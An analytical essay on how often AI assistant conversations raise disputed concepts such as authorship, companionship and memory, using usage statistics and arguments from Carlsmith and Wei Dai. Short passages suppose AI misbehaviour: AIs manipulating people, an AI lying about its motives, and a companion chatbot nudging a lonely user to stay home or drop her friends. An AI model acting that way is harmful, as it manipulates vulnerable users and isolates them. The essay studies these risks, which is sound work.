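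A type of conversation that makes up only 1% of the total can still reach many people. If each conversation has the same chance p of being of this type, independently of the others, the chance that a user with n conversations has at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a user with 30 conversations a month, this is 26%. Over a year it would be 97%.

Users differ, though, and affective use in particular comes largely from a small group. In each row of this table, 1% of all conversations are of the type in question, and every user has 30 conversations a month.

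| Who has these conversations | Share of their conversations | Users reached in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 26% |
| One user in 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| One user in 50 | 50% | 2% |

The middle row may be more realistic than the top one for companionship. Requests for writing help are probably more evenly spread, but no company has published the figures needed to check.

Thirty conversations a month is also more than many people have. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper has the same title as OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 60 conversations over up to three years. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and a quarter 193 or more. At a rate of 1% without clustering, the chance of at least one such conversation is 14% for a user with 15 conversations, 45% for one with 60 and 86%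 for one with 193.

People tend to use an assistant more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is cumulative, so it cannot fall. If conversations grew as fast as messages, a user who started with 30 a month would have 45 after six months, and the 26% would become 36%.

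### From percentages to daily messages

Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. OpenAI said that summer that the daily total had passed 3 billion, according to a Greek news report (Reporter.gr, *OpenAI*). The higher figure also covers business and education plans, so growth does not explain the whole difference.

The volume has probably risen since then. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives the company's user count for July 2026, which includes people who use only its coding product, Codex. A year earlier, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week. At that rate, a billion users would send about 3.7 billion messages a day. This estimate is rough because the two user counts cover different products and people's habits may have changed.

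| Share of messages | At 2.6 billion a day | At 3.7 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 million | 37 million |
| 0.03% | 0.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.001% | 26,000 | 37,000 |

Even a share of one in 100,000 would mean tens of thousands of messages a day. But at this scale almost any kind of request is common in absolute terms, including kinds nobody would call pervasive. The daily number is useful for deciding whether a problem deserves a team to work on it, but it can't show whether the problem is typical of what assistants do.

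Generated images need a separate count. Digital Trends reports that, by OpenAI's figure, users generate around 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers. If one in a thousand showed a recognisable real person (an invented rate), that would be 4 million images a week, many of them perhaps harmless.

### Other countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data help show whether the global averages hold in particular countries. The participants' histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The participants do paid online tasks through a company called Clickworker, and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

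Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories and found that Writing made up 21.5%, close to the global figure. When they grouped conversations by content, much as Clio does, they found large differences between countries. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Hardly anyone disputes who wrote a translated letter, so Pakistan could have a lower breakdown share for authorship than another country with the same contact share.

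In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations were about self-reflection and emotions, a group that wasn't among the 15 largest in any other country. This percentage isn't directly comparable to the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection, because a group that software forms from similar conversations can include some that a classifier would label as health or advice.

By the end of the period, the classifier labelled roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as Expressing, meaning that the user mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections. One of the researchers checked 194 conversations from all four countries by hand. Only 35% of the conversations with this label were labelled correctly, though the classifier found 78% of the real cases. Correcting for both errors (20% × 0.35 / 0.78) gives a share of about 9%. The correction is rough because the hand-checked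 sample contained few real cases.

Even real cases of Expressing are mostly not companionship. One researcher read 100 of the labelled conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request. A Nigerian user, for example, described paying an online seller who then went silent, and asked what to do. A few users gave the assistant a name or referred back to earlier sessions. Those conversations raise questions about friendship or memory, but the researchers didn't estimate how common they are.

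A panel that reads only English would also miss many personal conversations. In India, 69% of Expressing conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which users asked for a task, though most of this gap comes from the topics people talk about. OpenAI reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. Words for "friend" in other languages may cover a different range of relationships.

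OpenAI's regular country data are unlikely to help with rare concepts. According to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*, each month's figures come from one global sample of 100,000 messages, so a concept with a share of 0.03% would appear in about 30 of them. OpenAI published Multimedia estimates for 126 countries in the second quarter of 2026, and 30 messages would average about one for every four of those countries.

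Pictures of real people may also be more common in some countries than in others. OpenAI reports that Multimedia makes up more than 10% of messages in Brazil and Colombia, compared with 7.8% worldwide.

### Other products and younger users

The main studies of ChatGPT and Claude leave out companion apps, which are designed to provide company. Suppose 0.5% of messages to a general assistant seek company, and companion apps receive one twentieth as many messages, all of them seeking company. The combined share would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice to include the apps could affect the estimate more than any error in the classifier.

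Leaving out minors could have a similar effect. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, so it would be surprising if teenagers sent very few. If minors added 10% to the total and a tenth of their messages sought company, the same 0.5% would rise to 1.4%. The true effect could be smaller or larger.

The mix of adult users is changing as well. OpenAI found that over-35s sent a growing share of messages in almost every country, with gains of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia within a year. A share from 2025 could therefore be out of date even if no one has changed how they use ChatGPT.

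Some studies count tokens, which gives long conversations more weight because the model reads the whole conversation again for each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a conversation of 100 turns takes about 90 times as many tokens as one of ten turns. Role play can therefore make up a large part of the tokens even when few people do it.

Coding agents can dominate a token count even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reports that agents working through Codex account for 99.8% of output tokens "across the company", which seems to refer to use by OpenAI's own staff. In a count like that, one large software project could contribute far more tokens than a year of someone's evening conversations.

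It is also unclear whether program code counts as text under the border rule for authorship. The decision matters little for ChatGPT, where programming was only 4.2% of messages. It could change the contact share a great deal for Claude, where programming made up 33% of work-related conversations, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Chatterji and colleagues. I would leave code out unless the user presents it as evidence of her own skill, for instance in a job application. In other cases, a software company's contracts leave few questions about authorship open.

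### Arguments that breakdown is pervasive

One argument that breakdown is pervasive is that the four concepts are only examples. An assistant also has to apply concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which could bear on any reply.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, gives a reason to think such concepts will often need extending. He compares our judgements about familiar cases to a model's training data. We can use them to apply a concept within a certain range, but they don't settle how to apply it outside that range. Philosophers try to extend the concept by proposing a general account, testing it against their intuitions about unusual cases, and revising either the account or the intuitions, whichever seems less secure.

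Carlsmith expects AIs to face many such cases because they will know and be able to do things that people can't, in a world that AI has changed. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but people may still care very much which way an AI chooses. For example, two people can start from similar moral practices and still reach different conclusions about medical experiments on pigs. So AIs need both the ability to reason about concepts in ways people would endorse and the disposition to do so. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably have the ability, and worries more about the disposition.

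This makes extending concepts to new kinds of cases important to alignment, the problem of getting AIs to behave as people intend. Carlsmith writes that such generalisation plays "at least some key role". But it can be important and still be rare. His argument mostly concerns systems far more capable than people, whereas someone who wants a cover letter today is asking for help that people have given one another for decades.

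Carlsmith also gives reasons not to exaggerate the problem. An AI that is unsure can often ask. Recognising obvious misbehaviour, such as an AI lying about its motives, takes no subtle philosophy. And whatever puts a case at the edge of a concept often also makes it matter less. Someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, because the pattern lacks most of what he values in living things.

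Defenders of the pervasive view can answer that current assistants already extend concepts, and that users don't notice because the product has a default. This is ambiguity collapse again, and the same default may apply to a billion people.

I think this is right about the number of people affected, but it doesn't make each of those requests a case of breakdown. When people delete a file, many computers only move it to a bin, and few users feel that anyone has settled a dispute about deletion for them. If every smooth reply counted as a hidden dispute, no evidence could show that disputes were rare.

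A company could test the claim by picking 2,000 users who had asked its assistant to forget something and telling half of them exactly what remained stored. If the informed users deleted the rest much more often than the others, the default had been hiding something they cared about. A follow-up question could separate those who had misunderstood the product from those who think that keeping the chat means the assistant hasn't forgotten.

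It also helps to count decisions separately from requests. A company may decide once what "forget" will do and apply that decision to a million requests. The assistant then rarely has to make its own judgement, but the company's judgement affects many people.

### Arguments that breakdown is marginal

The main counterargument is that most requests in the contact share already have workable conventions, such as those for ghostwriters, secretaries and impressionists. This is probably true, because authorship makes up most of that share, and most authorship requests are for ordinary writing or editing.

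But these conventions developed under conditions that AI is changing. For cover letters, the change makes the convention less useful but no less clear, so it adds nothing to the breakdown share. This reply is more convincing for companionship, because there was never a convention for a friend who is always available, needs nothing and belongs to a company.

Another argument is that people rarely repair their concepts systematically, and manage well enough. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, discusses what happens when an agent's goals refer to things that don't appear in its new and better picture of the world. Physics describes particles and fields, but people care about friends, pain and themselves. To deal with this fully, we would have to translate everything we care about into the terms of physics, and Dai thinks we have little idea how.

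Instead, according to Dai, people keep their old picture of the world and their old values, and add rules of thumb for using the new physics where they need it. He considers this rather clever, because it lets us benefit from physics without first deciding which movements of particles count as pain. For example, an engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a chip and still care about her family without defining a family in terms of particles.

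People can treat AI in the same way. A teacher may keep her ordinary concept of authorship and add a rule that students must say where they used an assistant. A man who enjoys talking to a chatbot may keep calling it a friend and add a rule that he won't cancel dinner plans to talk to it. They can do this without a new theory of authorship or friendship, and may never need one.

Dai is less reassuring than this use of his observation suggests. He asks whether people can be confident that everything will "add up to moral normality", and he treats our lack of a real solution as a problem. He was also writing about physics, which doesn't respond to what people say, whereas a chatbot that says it missed the user can weaken the rule she made for herself about dinner.

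Local fixes also depend on somebody noticing a problem, which may not happen with a word as familiar as "remember". LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* makes the related point that when an AI system's picture of the world changes, the effects on its goals might go undetected until something goes wrong.

A fix that works for one person may not work for a company. Two users can have opposite rules about what a chatbot friend should say, and each can follow their own. The company has to choose one default for both, or give them a setting and choose its initial value. It could also let the assistant infer what each user wants, but then the assistant would be making the kind of judgement that is rare on the marginal view.

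### When severity matters more

Frequency matters most when mistakes are about equally harmful. If an assistant's uncertainty about a word mainly leads to an unnecessary question or an awkward sentence, the number of such cases is a good guide to how much trouble they cause. When some mistakes are much more harmful than others, we need to multiply the number of cases by the harm in each one.

Suppose a dispute comes up in 1% of messages, and the user loses ten seconds each time the assistant gets it wrong. A dispute that comes up in 0.001% of messages, with the same error rate, would do as much total damage if the user lost just under three hours per error. Many harms are much worse. A person who withdraws from her friends, or who gets disastrous advice from an imitation of her dead father, may lose far more than three hours.

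Carlsmith's main example of a very high-stakes concept is manipulation. He thinks that AIs systematically manipulating humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and that we don't understand well where legitimate influence ends. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric may or may not be.

Asking people may also not help with manipulation. The situation might be too complicated for them to understand, or there might be no time. The question could influence the answer, if an AI can predict that one wording will get a "yes" and another a "no". Carlsmith is mostly concerned with superintelligent systems, but a weaker version of this last problem could arise with an AI companion today. If a lonely user asks whether to stay and talk or go out, the reply "I'd love to hear more, but it's up to you" may keep her at home even though it leaves the choice to her.

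A low contact share therefore seems less reassuring for companionship than for the other three concepts. Its disputes tend to involve the same people repeatedly, and a mistake can build up over months. Impersonation can also harm somebody who isn't part of the conversation and can't correct the mistake, such as the friend who confides in an agent. By contrast, a wrong view of who wrote a routine work email usually does no harm, no matter how many such emails people send.

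But the severity of a harm supports the case for concept breakdown only if the disputed concept helped cause that harm. If a chatbot encourages a user to drop all her friends, the reply is bad whether or not the chatbot counts as a friend. Fixing it requires a better rule about isolation, which doesn't depend on a theory of friendship. To show that rare disputes do serious harm, researchers would have to find replies that a reasonable person on one side of the dispute would defend and a reasonable person on the other would call harmful. Replies to users who ask a companion chatbot whether it wants them to stay would be a good place to look.
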